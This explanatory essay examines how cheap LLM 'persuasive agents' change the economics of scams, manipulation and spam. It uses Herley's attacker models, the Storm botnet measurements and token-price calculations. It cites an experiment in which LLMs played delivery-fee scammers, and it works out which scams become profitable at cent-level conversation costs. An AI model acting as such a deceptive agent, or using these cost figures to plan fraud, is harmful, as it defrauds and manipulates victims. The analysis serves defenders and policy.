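# Persuasive AI agents at almost no cost per contact: which scams, manipulation and harassment become worthwhile, and which defences raise the cost

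## Why conversation used to be the expensive part of persuasion

Much online fraud has two stages. The attacker first sends a message to many strangers, such as an email about an inheritance, a "wrong number" text or an advertisement for free furniture. Someone then has to talk to the few who answer, for minutes or for months, until they pay or give up. Email made the first stage almost free decades ago, but people still had to carry out the second.

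Scams that relied on conversation needed a great many workers. OHCHR's *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office on scam compounds in South-East Asia, puts the workforce at 300,000 or more, from 66 countries, and finds that recruiters deceived most of these people about the work or the conditions. *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia's multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026) describes working days of up to 19 hours and a Thai survivor who had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to another compound. Some workers find targets, write scripts or move money instead of talking to victims, but the compounds need thousands of people because keeping up conversations takes far more labour than sending email.

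Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now hold those conversations. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten LLMs play the seller in a delivery-fee scam against simulated buyers, and paid at most $18 for 1,200 conversations, or about 1.5 cents each. A *persuasive agent* is an AI system of this kind that converses on its own to get someone to do or believe something, often to make a payment, but sometimes to vote a certain way or buy something. Which attacks these agents make worthwhile depends on how much an attacker spends and how much the attack brings in.

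### When an attack pays

A *contact* is a first message or call to a target. A *conversation* is the exchange that follows a reply. The *conversion rate* is the share of contacts that end in what the attacker wants, such as a payment. *Fixed costs*, such as writing a script or setting up servers, stay the same however many people the attacker targets. *Marginal cost* is the added cost of one more contact or conversation.

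An attempt pays when the chance of success, *p*, times the gain from a success, *G*, exceeds the cost of the attempt, *c*:

*p* × *G* > *c*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker sends a million emails for $100 and gets 1,000 replies. One in a hundred of the people who reply will pay $300 if someone talks to them for long enough, so the attacker takes in $3,000 from ten victims, or one for every 100,000 emails. If a worker's time costs $6 per conversation, the attacker spends $6,100 and loses $3,100. If a persuasive agent has the same conversations for five cents each, the attacker spends $150 and makes $2,850. The scam needs 21 victims to make money with human workers, but only one with the agent. The emails account for less than 2% of the attacker's spending with human workers and two thirds of it with the agent.

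In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, writes the condition for a worthwhile attack as E{G} − C > 0, meaning that the average gain must exceed the cost. The average covers every attempt, including the failures, and the cost includes finding the victims and turning whatever the attacker steals into money. Herley argues that these costs matter, though people often treat them as small enough to neglect. If any attack really cost nothing, attackers would aim it at everyone all the time, and spam would overwhelm all other traffic. On this view, cost is the main limit on attackers even when it is low, as it is at a cent and a half per conversation.

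### Attacks that scale and attacks that take effort for each target

A *threat model* describes who would attack, how, for what gain, and what stops them. The traditional model in computer security has a single defender, Alice, and a single determined attacker who tries every available attack until one works, so Alice must block them all. Herley points out that this cannot describe everybody. Roughly two billion people were online at the time, so even two million attackers would have had a thousand users each to attack. Most people also ignore most security advice and are not regularly harmed, which makes no sense if a persistent attacker is working on every one of them.

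The explanation in Herley (2010), *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, is based on how costs grow with the number of targets. In a *scalable attack*, the cost hardly depends on that number. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, then C(2N) is far less than 2C(N). Phishing emails, which imitate a bank or an employer to steal passwords, are scalable, and so are viruses that spread by themselves. A non-scalable attack takes effort for each target, so twice as many targets cost twice as much. An attack is non-scalable if, for example, the attacker studies each victim before writing to them.

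In 2008, researchers measured a spam campaign sent through Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and found that 350 million emails brought in about $2,800. If the campaign just broke even, it also cost about $2,800. An attacker who spent the same money on minimum-wage labour, at one hour per target, could reach 386 people, which is about 900,000 times fewer.

Herley cites an experiment in which generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%. That 4.5-fold improvement does little to make up for reaching hundreds of thousands of times fewer people. Personalising the mass campaign was not practical either. Each of those 350 million emails earned less than a thousandth of a cent, so even a 4.5-fold rise in success would justify spending only two or three thousandths of a cent on tailoring each one. That is too little to pay a person, so personalisation at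 that scale had to be fully automatic.

That leaves richer victims. Let N be the number of people an attacker reaches, Y the share who succumb, and V the average amount taken from each. To do as well as the mass attacker (s) on the same budget, the targeted attacker (n) needs

N<sub>n</sub> × Y<sub>n</sub> × V<sub>n</sub> ≥ N<sub>s</sub> × Y<sub>s</sub> × V<sub>s</sub>

If a targeted attacker reaches 10,000 times fewer people than a mass attacker but takes 1,000 times as much from each victim, the success rate still has to be ten times as high to earn as much. To find victims worth that much, the attacker needs value to be concentrated in a few people who can be identified. Wealth and fame are both concentrated enough, and often visible enough. But the same concentration puts nearly everyone else below the average. Herley puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%.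 Even if the true share is several times that, most people are worth less than the average to a thief, and an attacker who pays for each attempt does better to leave them alone.

Competition from mass attackers further reduces the profit of an attacker who works by hand. Mass attackers steal passwords and hijack computers in bulk, which drives down the price of both, and they can respond by attacking more people. "In that case, you attack everyone as often as possible," Herley said of them in a talk covered in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010). The targeted attacker gains less from each victim, while the cost per victim stays the same.

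An alarming story about a single victim can be true and still be a poor guide to what most people face. For example, the name of someone's dog may be the answer to their bank security question. According to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), knowing that name would open the occasional account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Ordinary people were safe in large part because targeting them individually wasn't worth an hour of an attacker's time.

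Conversation falls on the expensive side of this line. Herley uses the example of the "419" scam, an advance-fee fraud named after a section of the Nigerian criminal code. It begins as a scalable email campaign, but each person who replies adds a labour cost, because someone has to manipulate them individually. Many who reply will never pay, so the scammer also has to choose whom to pursue, a problem Herley modelled in a separate 2012 paper.

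Persuasive agents have cut the cost of a conversation from dollars to cents, but they do not make conversation scalable in the strict sense. LLM providers charge by the amount of text, so twice as many conversations still cost about twice as much. At a cent and a half, a conversation costs nearly 2,000 times what each email in the Storm campaign earned, so a spammer selling the same product could not afford one with every address on the list. Conversations with only the few people who answer would be a minor expense.

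### Five costs, and the one that falls

An attacker who wants money faces five costs: reaching people, holding accounts and identities to reach them from, conversing with them, turning their payments into money the attacker can keep and spend (*cash-out*), and the risk of punishment. Persuasive agents directly lower the cost of conversing.

Reaching people by email was already cheap, so AI agents can save little on it. Other channels are harder to access. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists access to delivery infrastructure among the remaining limits on automated fraud, along with slow responses and the difficulty of keeping up a convincing persona.

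Accounts have a market price. Most platforms send a code by text message to check that a new user has a phone number, and vendors with racks of SIM cards receive those codes for paying customers. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, reports an average price per verification of $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. A WhatsApp verification averages $1.02 worldwide. That would pay for nearly 70 conversations at the cost Squire measured. If WhatsApp closes the account before the attacker has held that many, the account is the bigger expense. (Squire's conversations were short, usually reaching payment by the third turn, and a scam that takes weeks of chat would shift the balance. The study also left out the cost of accounts altogether.)

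Scam operations needed people to talk to victims, and either paid them wages or forced them to work behind guards and locked gates. How much cheaper these conversations could become is much clearer than how far criminals have taken advantage of this. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, found no reports of LLM agents running one from start to finish, and found that human operators were still critical.

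Getting money out of a stolen account is harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Herley explains that thieves therefore rely on money mules, people who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse, often without knowing they are part of a fraud. Thieves can use each mule only once or twice. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, not of stolen passwords, limits the business of stealing passwords, and that this is why stolen bank credentials reportedly sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

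Cryptocurrency has changed how scammers move money, but they still pay to launder it. The blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis, in a chapter that Asia Times republished, describes dealers who sell cryptocurrency from crime at discounts that sometimes reach 10–20%, because the buyer takes on the risk of seizure. It also finds that mule networks still rely mostly on recruited people who move the money through their own accounts. The discount reduces *G* in the profit condition. At those rates, a $300 payment is worth $240 to $270 to the scammer, however little the scammer spent to obtain it.

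The risk of punishment was already small before AI agents. In England and Wales, according to the Police Foundation, a policing think tank, victims report fewer than a third of frauds and police deem only 3.5% of those reports suitable for investigation, so barely one fraud in a hundred gets that far. In South-East Asia, OHCHR relays complaints that raids are ad hoc and that compounds soon reopen or move. Occasionally the losses are very large. In October 2025 the United States announced the seizure of 127,000 bitcoins, worth $14 billion, in its case against the head of Cambodia's Prince Holding Group. Agents might lower the risk a little, since an operation with no captive workforce has no compound to raid and no escaped workers to testify. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* predicts that police pressure on the compounds will push scammers towards automation.

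Herley advised defenders to look among non-scalable attacks for those they could safely ignore, which was good advice while effort for each target meant human effort. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers used to choose between depth and breadth, which left the average person with little to fear from a targeted attack, but that LLMs could let attackers have both. Ransomware, for example, locks everyone's files because nearly everyone wants them back, but a blackmailer could use an LLM to search each victim's messages for a secret that this particular person would pay to keep. Mistakes by the model would not make the attack unprofitable, since an attacker who fails in 10% of attempts loses only about 10% of the takings. Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of their attacks were still too expensive to run widely, but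 expected falling prices to change that. Defenders therefore need to reassess attacks they once dismissed as possible but not worthwhile. Such an attack may now be profitable if the cost of reading and talking was what ruled it out, but probably still isn't if the obstacle was getting accounts or cashing out.

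## What spam campaigns earned from nearly free messages

Whether a spam campaign pays depends on its conversion rate, and before 2008 hardly anyone outside the trade knew it. The best-known figure, from a 2003 Wall Street Journal investigation of a single spammer, was about one sale for every 2,800 emails. Joshua Corman of IBM said that spam from Storm, the network behind the 350-million-email campaign in Herley's comparison, was making "millions and millions of dollars every day". *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured the conversion rate using spam that Storm was already sending, so the researchers did not have to become spammers themselves.

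### How the researchers followed the spam

Storm's hijacked computers formed a network called a botnet. A few master servers issued the orders. Infected computers called workers sent the email, and others called proxies relayed orders from the master servers to the workers and the workers' reports back. A newly infected computer became a proxy if outside machines could connect to it, and a worker if they couldn't.

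The researchers exploited this by infecting eight machines of their own, making them reachable from outside, and waiting for workers to connect. Each worker that requested a job received a message template, a list of addresses, and lists of words and links to fill in. The researchers changed the links as the jobs passed through their proxies, so that the spam advertised websites they had built. They also added their own test accounts to the address lists to see which spam filters caught the messages, and removed those accounts from the delivery reports so that Storm's operators wouldn't notice.

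One of the websites was a near-exact copy of the online pharmacy that Storm advertised. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error page, and the site never asked for a name or card number. The other imitated a greeting-card site that Storm used to infect more computers. Its download only sent a signal to the researchers when somebody ran it. Kanich and colleagues argued that using these sites could only reduce harm, since the same people would have received the same spam anyway, and anyone who clicked now reached a safe site.

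Many of the visitors were programs that security companies and other researchers ran to inspect sites advertised in spam. To avoid counting these as interested people, the team excluded any address that behaved like a program, for example by loading no images or by arriving without the code included in each pharmacy email's link. The excluded addresses made 87% of all non-image requests to the pharmacy site.

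### From 350 million emails to 28 sales

The study covered one pharmacy campaign and two rounds of the greeting-card campaign, the second timed for April Fool's Day 2008.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Greeting card | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Reached an inbox | unknown | unknown | unknown |
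| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases, or downloads run | 28 | 316 | 225 |

(The paper gives 38.7 million as the April Fool total in another place, which makes little difference to the rates.)

About three quarters of the pharmacy emails did not get past the recipient's mail server, because the address didn't exist or the server refused the sender. Of the workers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared at some point on one widely used blacklist. Spam filters then removed most of the remaining emails. The researchers could not measure the overall share filtered, but in their test accounts Gmail let about one pharmacy email in 15,000 into the inbox, Hotmail let in none, and their own department's filter let in about one in 760.

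The project's website, CCIED's *Spamalytics*, reports one purchase per 12.5 million pharmacy emails. Other sources, such as Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), give one in 3 million, which is based on the same 28 sales but counts only the emails that mail servers accepted. About one in 376 visits to the pharmacy site led to an attempted purchase, while one in 12 visits to the greeting-card sites ended with someone running the download. People evidently need much less persuasion to open a free card than to spend $100.

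The 28 orders, all but one for "male-enhancement" products, came to $2,731.88 over 26 days. Kanich and colleagues estimated that their proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm's workers, so the whole botnet may have taken in around $7,000 a day on average, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. Their figure of $3.5 million a year uses the higher number and assumes that Storm sent pharmacy spam every day. If Storm paused as often as it did during those 26 days, the total would be closer to $2.6 million. Both totals are a small fraction of what Storm would have earned at Corman's figure of millions of dollars a day.

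These figures are less precise than they look. With a count of only 28, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 40. The researchers counted a sale whenever someone reached the purchase page, but could not tell whether that person would have paid. Repeat customers, on the other hand, would have raised the total. The researchers "caution strongly" against using their rates "to justify assumptions in any other context". The rates describe one botnet selling one kind of product for less than a month, so they can't be used to estimate how many people would give money to a chatbot.

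### A few dollars per million messages

The revenue comes to $7.86 per million emails. The spammer probably kept half of that, or about $3.90. Online pharmacies of this kind usually ran affiliate programmes, which supplied the goods and paid a commission to whoever brought in the customer. Kanich and colleagues found that commissions were typically 40–50%.

Spammers for hire typically charged just under $80 per million messages. At that price the campaign would have cost more than $25,000 and earned about $1,370 in commission, so the researchers concluded that hiring a spammer would have to be 20 times cheaper to be profitable.

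Direct mail cost at least $250,000 per million items, but about 2% of recipients responded, so each response cost roughly $12. Spam was over 3,000 times cheaper to send, at $80 per million messages. At that price, each sale from the Storm botnet's spam would still have cost nearly $1,000 in sending fees, for an order of about $98.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier commented in *The Economics of Spam* (Schneier on Security, 2008) that one sale in ten million is acceptable when sending is almost free. With a commission of about $49 per sale, that rate earns $4.90 per million emails, so it is profitable only if sending them costs less than that. A price of $80 per million is less than a hundredth of a cent per email, but it is still about 16 times what the emails would earn.

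Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway, and Kanich and colleagues suspected that it was profitable because the botnet's owners sent it themselves and collected the commission, instead of charging a client for delivery. The greeting-card campaign must have been the owners' own work, since its purpose was to enlarge the botnet. The pharmacy campaign's address list had a nearly identical mix of email providers to the greeting-card list, and both campaigns used addresses that Storm had copied from the hard drives of infected computers. Storm's smaller campaigns showed neither pattern, which would make sense if they were sent for paying clients.

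The Russian spammer Peter Levashov later admitted running Storm, according to CyberScoop's *Pioneering spammer Peter Levashov is sentenced to time served after 33 months*, and a *Sentencing memorandum* (2021) describes him as one of several people who developed it. According to a US filing quoted in emptywheel's *turns out alaska wont get to see russian hacker pyotr levashov* (2017), he operated the botnet from January 2007 to September 2008, which includes the weeks of the study, and its spam was connected with sales of grey-market drugs. This fits the researchers' guess but doesn't prove it, because Levashov could have earned either a commission on the pills or a fee for sending the spam. In forum advertisements, he offered to send a million messages for $200 if they promoted products such as counterfeit goods, $300 for fake job offers, including those that recruit money mules, and $500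 for phishing.

Other prices from the period were similar for small orders and much lower in bulk. eWeek reported a price of $150–200 to mail a million addresses, plus $20–100 for the list. The evidence in *The Underground Economy of Spam* is unusually good, because in 2010 Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues obtained 16 servers belonging to operators of the Cutwail botnet and a copy of a private forum for spammers. The forum's members charged $100–500 per million emails, but for $10,000 a month a customer could rent a botnet capable of sending 100 million emails a day. At full capacity, that is $3.33 per million emails, slightly less than the $3.90 per million that Storm's pharmacy spam earned.

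So the twentyfold discount did exist two years later, for anyone able to send three billion emails a month. It would not have made them rich. If such a customer had done exactly as well as Storm, they would have cleared about $1,800 a month before other expenses. Address lists on the same forum cost $25–50 per million, so a single list of 100 million addresses could have turned the profit into a loss. (Bulk discounts might have saved it.)

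A botnet's owners were in a different position from their customers. Kanich and colleagues guessed that Storm's main cost was the labour of two or three good programmers, which half of $3.5 million a year would easily cover. Storm may therefore have been a good business overall, even though it made very little on each message. But any added cost per message would have hurt the owners as much as their customers. An extra thousandth of a cent per email is $10 per million emails, which is more than the pharmacy campaign earned from that many. Kanich and colleagues drew the hopeful conclusion that spammers with such small margins would be vulnerable to new defences.

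Spammers can also push the cost of a defence back down. When email providers began asking new users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, spammers hired people to solve the puzzles. Conversable Economist quotes figures showing that the advertised wage for this work fell from nearly $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to $1 in 2009. Other defences target parts of the business that are harder to replace, such as the few banks that process spammers' card payments.

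Even on margins this thin, a spammer could have afforded to have a persuasive agent talk to everyone who clicked. At the 1.5 cents per conversation that Squire measured, talking to all 10,522 visitors to the pharmacy site would have cost about $158. Four more sales, on top of the 28 made, would have covered that. Nobody knows whether an agent would have won those four sales, but trying one would have cost less than the commission on the original 28.

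### What spam cost everyone else

Spammers have no reason to count the time other people spend deleting spam. Storm sent about 12.4 million pharmacy emails for each sale. If one in a thousand reached an inbox and each took five seconds to delete, one sale would take up about 17 hours of other people's time, worth about $430 at $25 an hour. The spammer's commission on that sale was about $49.

The *externality ratio* of an activity is the cost it imposes on others divided by what the people who do it earn. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated a ratio of around 100 to 1 for the whole spam business. They put the cost to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion a year, and the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertised at about $200 million. In a draft from the same year, also titled *The Economics of Spam*, Reiley and Rao (2012) estimated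 that the ratio for spam was at least 100 times that for pollution from cars and three times that for car theft.

The revenue figure relies on researchers who had infiltrated spam operations, as the Storm team did. The economist Joshua Gans, who discussed the paper at a conference, explained the cost side in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012). About $14 billion was users' time, at five seconds per message and $25 an hour, which implies roughly 400 billion unwanted emails a year getting past the filters. Another $6.5 billion was what businesses spent on keeping spam out, a guess that happened to be close to the annual revenue of the security company Symantec. (Together these come to slightly more than the published total.)

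Gans doubted the five-second figure. People he asked took about one second, which would cut the cost of users' time to $2.8 billion and the ratio to about 46 to 1. He objected that money spent on security software is income for the firms that sell it, so not all of it is a loss to society. He also put spammers' earnings at around $300 million, 50% more than the published figure. With one second per message, $300 million in earnings and no technology costs, the ratio is still about 9 to 1.

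Other choices in the estimate make the ratio too low. It compares costs in the United States with revenue from the whole world, and it uses gross revenue, before spammers and merchants paid for computers, hosting and the pills. The exact figure of 100 is unreliable, but the errors would have to be much larger for the harm to be as small as the gain.

Spam filters had prevented most of the potential harm. Rao and Reiley estimated that without them users would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion a year, though they added that people would probably give up on email long before that. Gans suggested treating the $8–20 billion a year as the price of a system in which strangers can write to anyone, and wondered whether people might be better off with a closed circle of contacts.

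## How cheap conversation changes whom an attacker pursues

Storm's owners could send their spam to everyone, but a scammer who answers replies by hand has to choose whom to talk to. Herley modelled that choice in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). The cost of pursuing one person is one of the model's few variables, so we can also use the model to work out what happens when that cost falls from dollars to cents.

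### Attackers have false positives too

Herley's idea was that attackers make false positives, as a spam filter does when it blocks a legitimate email. A *viable target* is someone who would yield a gain if the attacker pursued them to the end. An *attacker's false positive* is someone the attacker spends effort on for no gain. Being rich isn't enough to make someone a viable target. A thief who steals a banking password but cannot move the money irreversibly gains nothing, and neither does a scammer whose target believes everything for three weeks and then backs out at the last step.

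In a population of N people, the *victim density*, *d*, is the share who are viable. Pursuing someone who isn't viable loses the attacker C, the cost of the attempt. Pursuing someone who is viable earns G, the gain after subtracting that cost, so a $70 theft that takes $1 of labour has a G of $69.

Suppose the attacker pursues a fraction *tp* of the viable people (the true positive rate) and a fraction *fp* of everyone else (the false positive rate). The expected return is the gain from the viable people minus the cost of the others:

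E{R} = (*d* × *tp* × G − (1 − *d*) × *fp* × C) × N

The simplest strategy is to pursue everyone, which makes *tp* and *fp* both equal to 1. The return is then positive only if

*d* > C / (G + C)

If one person in 100 is viable, for example, G has to be more than 99 times C. If C is practically zero, a few victims are enough to make the attack worthwhile.

When pursuing everyone would lose money, the attacker has to guess who is viable. In the model, the attacker scores each person using known details, such as where they live or work, and pursues those who score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold adds both viable people and false positives. A graph of *tp* against *fp* for every threshold is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the attacker pursues nobody, and ends at the top right, where the attacker pursues everybody. It is steep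 at first, because viable people are most common among the highest scores, and then flattens.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the score separates viable people from the rest. It is the chance that a randomly chosen viable person scores higher than a randomly chosen person who isn't viable. Guessing at random gives 0.5, and a perfect score gives 1.

To find the most profitable threshold, imagine lowering it slightly, so that *tp* rises by Δ*tp* and *fp* by Δ*fp*. The extra viable people bring in *d* × Δ*tp* × G × N, and the extra false positives cost (1 − *d*) × Δ*fp* × C × N. Lowering the threshold pays until these two amounts are equal, which happens when

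Δ*tp* / Δ*fp* = ((1 − *d*) / *d*) × (C / G)

The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve. When the slope is high, the attacker is near the bottom left of the curve and pursues very few people. The slope is higher when victims are rarer or conversations are more expensive.

Herley gives an example with an AUC of 0.9 and a G nine times as large as C. If 10% of people are viable, the slope is 1, and the attacker does best to pursue 82% of the viable people and 18% of the rest. If only 1% are viable, the slope is 11, and the attacker does best to pursue 34% of the viable people and 1.3% of the rest. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore reduces actual victims by a factor of 24. The attacker then never contacts two thirds of the people who would have paid, because they look too much like people who wouldn't.

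### Why the letter mentioned Nigeria

A 419 scammer has no list of gullible people and cannot see gullibility from outside. According to Herley, the opening letter screens for it. In one online collection of these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named some other West African country. Naming Nigeria made the scam easy to recognise, since Google at the time suggested "Nigerian scam" to people who had only typed "Nigeria". Anyone who has heard of the scam, looks it up or asks a sensible relative drops out before taking up any of the scammer's time. Herley expected that a more believable letter would attract more replies, including more from people who could be profitably scammed, and still earn less.

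Suppose an absurd scam letter gets 100 replies, 10 of them from people who will eventually pay $1,000 each. A believable letter gets 2,000 replies, 20 of them from such people. If handling each reply costs $20 in labour, the absurd letter makes $8,000 and the believable one loses $20,000. If a persuasive agent handles each reply for five cents, the absurd letter makes $9,995 and the believable one $19,900. The believable letter is more profitable whenever a reply costs less than about $5.26 to handle, so an agent would not have to be particularly cheap to give a scammer a reason to change the wording.

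Herley had no data on which letters made money. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* calls this perhaps the weakest point in his argument and offers several other explanations. Scammers may simply copy a format that worked for their friends and relatives. A scammer based in Nigeria may also need to set the story there, because some victims travel to check that the business is real. In one account, a man impersonating a minister received an American "partner" in government offices, which would be difficult to arrange in Romania. Or most Nigerian letters may come from beginners who rarely succeed, while a few better scammers make their money with different stories.

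Counting letters can't show which explanation is right, because all of them predict many letters about Nigeria. Cognition and Culture suggests looking for scammers who pretend to be in Nigeria when they aren't, though even they might be copying others. The model's arithmetic is the same whether or not the letters were written to put off people who won't send money, because an attacker who pays for each conversation has a reason to avoid such people.

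### When pursuing someone costs a thousandth as much

The table uses Herley's example and lowers only C. It assumes 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are viable, a G of $90 and the same score, with an AUC of 0.9. The percentages in the first row are Herley's. The other figures are new calculations with his formulas, assuming, as he did, that scores are normally distributed in both groups.

| Cost of pursuing one person | Viable people pursued | Other people pursued | Profit with the best threshold | Profit from pursuing everyone |
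|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 338 (34%) | 1,280 (1.3%) | $17,700 | −$900,000 |
| $1 | 803 (80%) | 16,700 (17%) | $55,600 | −$9,000 |
| 10 cents | 983 (98%) | 61,600 (62%) | $82,300 | $80,100 |
| 1 cent | 1,000 (nearly 100%) | 93,400 (94%) | $89,000 | $89,000 |

(G would really rise slightly as C fell, because the attacker would keep more of each payment. In the second row, that would change the shares to 82% and 18%.)

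Between the first row and the last, the number of victims roughly triples, while the number of people the attacker pursues rises almost sixtyfold. The number of false positives for every victim rises from about four at $10 per person to 93 at one cent. Most of the growth is therefore in attempts on people who won't pay, and who lose only time and peace of mind.

The additional victims are people whom the attacker previously mistook for bad prospects. They might have seemed too careful or too well informed, but they would have paid if someone had tried to persuade them.

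Screening targets also loses nearly all its value as conversation gets cheaper. When conversation costs $10 per person, screening turns a loss of $900,000 into a profit. When it costs one cent, an attacker who skips screening and pursues everyone gives up about $25 out of $89,000.

Lower costs matter even more for scams that work on only a few people. Herley shows that a population is safer when its members fall for different scams. If the viable people in his example were split into 20 groups, each vulnerable to a different scam, the victim density for each scam would fall to a twentieth, and the attacker would pursue only 2% of the viable people instead of 34%. At a thousandth of the cost, by the same calculation, the attacker would pursue 96% of them. Each scam would also go to nearly half of everyone else, so the average person would face about nine of the 20. This leaves out the cost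 of devising 20 scams, which an LLM might also reduce.

### The price of a conversation in late 2026

LLM providers charge by the *token*, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, and they charge separately for what a model reads and what it writes. The model rereads its instructions and the whole conversation every time it replies, so later replies cost more than earlier ones.

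Suppose an agent has a text conversation of ten turns, each with one message from the target and one reply. The agent's instructions take up 1,000 tokens, and every message is 50 tokens long. Before each reply, the model also writes 200 tokens of reasoning, which the target never sees and the model does not reread. The model reads 1,050 tokens on the first turn and 1,950 on the tenth. Over all ten turns, it reads 15,000 tokens and writes 2,500.

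DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a cheap model with *open weights*, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Its developer charges $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written at peak hours, and half as much at other times, according to Merge's price listing, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) gives nearly the same prices in yuan. At the top of the market, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* list the same standard prices for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

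| | Tokens | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 15,000 | $0.0045 | $0.12 |
| Writing | 2,500 | $0.0030 | $0.10 |
| Whole conversation | 17,500 | $0.0075 | $0.22 |

The cheap model costs 0.75 cents, or less than 0.4 cents outside peak hours. The leading models cost about 30 times as much. Providers give a large discount on text that a model has recently processed, which could lower the price with GPT-6.2 Astra to about 12 cents.

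Voice is more expensive. OpenAI charges five cents a minute for its GPT-Live voice models, so a five-minute call costs 25 cents, plus the cost of any other model that reasons in the background. If GPT-6.2 Astra handled that reasoning on every turn, at the price in the table, the call would cost 47 cents in total.

OpenAI charges by the token for another of its voice models, gpt-realtime-2.1, counting ten tokens for each second the person speaks and 20 for each second the model speaks. In a call with five minutes of speech, split equally between the two sides over ten turns, the target's speech comes to 1,500 tokens and the agent's to 3,000. The model reprocesses the conversation at every turn, so its audio input totals 21,750 tokens. The call costs about 35 cents if the discount applies to everything the model has already processed, and about 95 cents if it never applies.

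A cheaper way is to turn the target's speech into text, have DeepSeek's model write the replies, and have another program read them aloud. The ten-turn conversation above contains about 750 words, or roughly five minutes of speech. The call would cost about three cents at the $0.0045 a minute that OpenAI has listed for transcription, not counting the synthetic voice and the phone line.

Human labour is sometimes cheaper. Five minutes at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour costs 60 cents, but at $2 an hour it costs 17 cents, less than GPT-Live. Wages understate the cost of a call, because the scammers also pay for time between calls, supervision and, in the compounds, guards. Even so, a phone scam run from a low-wage country would save little by using the most expensive voice models. The large savings come from text and cheap models.

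These prices determine how rare viable victims can be before pursuing everyone who replies stops being profitable. For a $70 theft, G and C add up to $70, so the viable share must be greater than C divided by $70. At $1 of labour per conversation, at least one person in 70 has to be viable. At the 22 cents that a leading model costs, it is about one in 320, and at half a cent, one in 14,000. Half a cent is realistic, because when Squire's simulated sellers asked for a $70 delivery fee, the four cheapest models cost less than half a cent per successful payment.

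These figures leave out the cost of accounts. If a $1.02 WhatsApp verification lasts for 20 conversations, it adds about five cents to each. The scam then needs one viable person in about 1,250, and switching to an even cheaper model would hardly change that. Pursuing everyone makes sense only when all the costs of each additional person are low.

### Small budgets and unknown odds

The most profitable threshold is the one that earns the most on average over many attempts, but a scammer can run out of money first. Herley imagines an attack in which one person in 10,000 is a viable target, each attempt costs $20 and a success earns $20,000. He puts the chance that a scammer with $10,000 goes broke before finding a victim at 60%.

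That estimate is too pessimistic because Herley gives every attempt a one-in-1,000 chance of success, which is the chance for the least promising person worth pursuing. Everyone else above the threshold is a better prospect. With an AUC of 0.9, the average chance is about one in 410 and the risk of going broke is about 30%, which is still high enough to deter many people from trying. Herley expected scammers with small budgets to pursue only the most promising people. If they insisted on one victim in every 20 attempts, they would set a far stricter threshold and forgo most of the possible profit.

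At half a cent per attempt, an attacker can afford a long run of failures. Even if each attempt has only a one in 1,000 chance of success, about 4,600 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one victim. Those attempts would cost $92,000 at $20 each, and $23 at half a cent each.

Low costs also help scammers learn the odds. Before trying, an attacker doesn't know the victim density, the typical gain or the accuracy of the score. In Herley's example, an attacker overestimates the number of viable people tenfold and the gain per dollar spent fivefold, and believes the score is 99% accurate when it is 90% accurate. This attacker earns almost 7,000 times less than expected.

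A better score would help, but Herley argues that building one is a "Catch-22". When victims are rare, the attack needs a very accurate score to make money, and developing one might take hundreds of known victims. If one person in 10,000 is viable, finding 100 victims at random takes about a million attempts. That costs $20 million at $20 per attempt but only $5,000 at half a cent, which the victims' payments could cover. At half a cent, the attacker needs the score much less, because he can afford to pursue everybody. It would still help an attacker who is short of accounts or has to pass promising targets to human workers.

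In 2012, Herley concluded that some attacks that work on only a very small share of people posed no economic threat to anyone. That no longer holds for attacks whose main cost was conversation.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a single attacker, a fixed number of viable people and a fixed gain from each, but real scammers compete. A person who has just lost their savings has nothing left for the next scammer, and someone who has received five similar messages this week may not believe the sixth. Cheap conversations are available to every attacker, so the victim density should fall as more join in. In the last row of the table above, it could drop from one in 100 to about one in 9,000 before pursuing everyone became unprofitable. Scammers might therefore keep arriving long after the early ones had taken most of the money. The table's profits are what a lone attacker could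 make before that happened.

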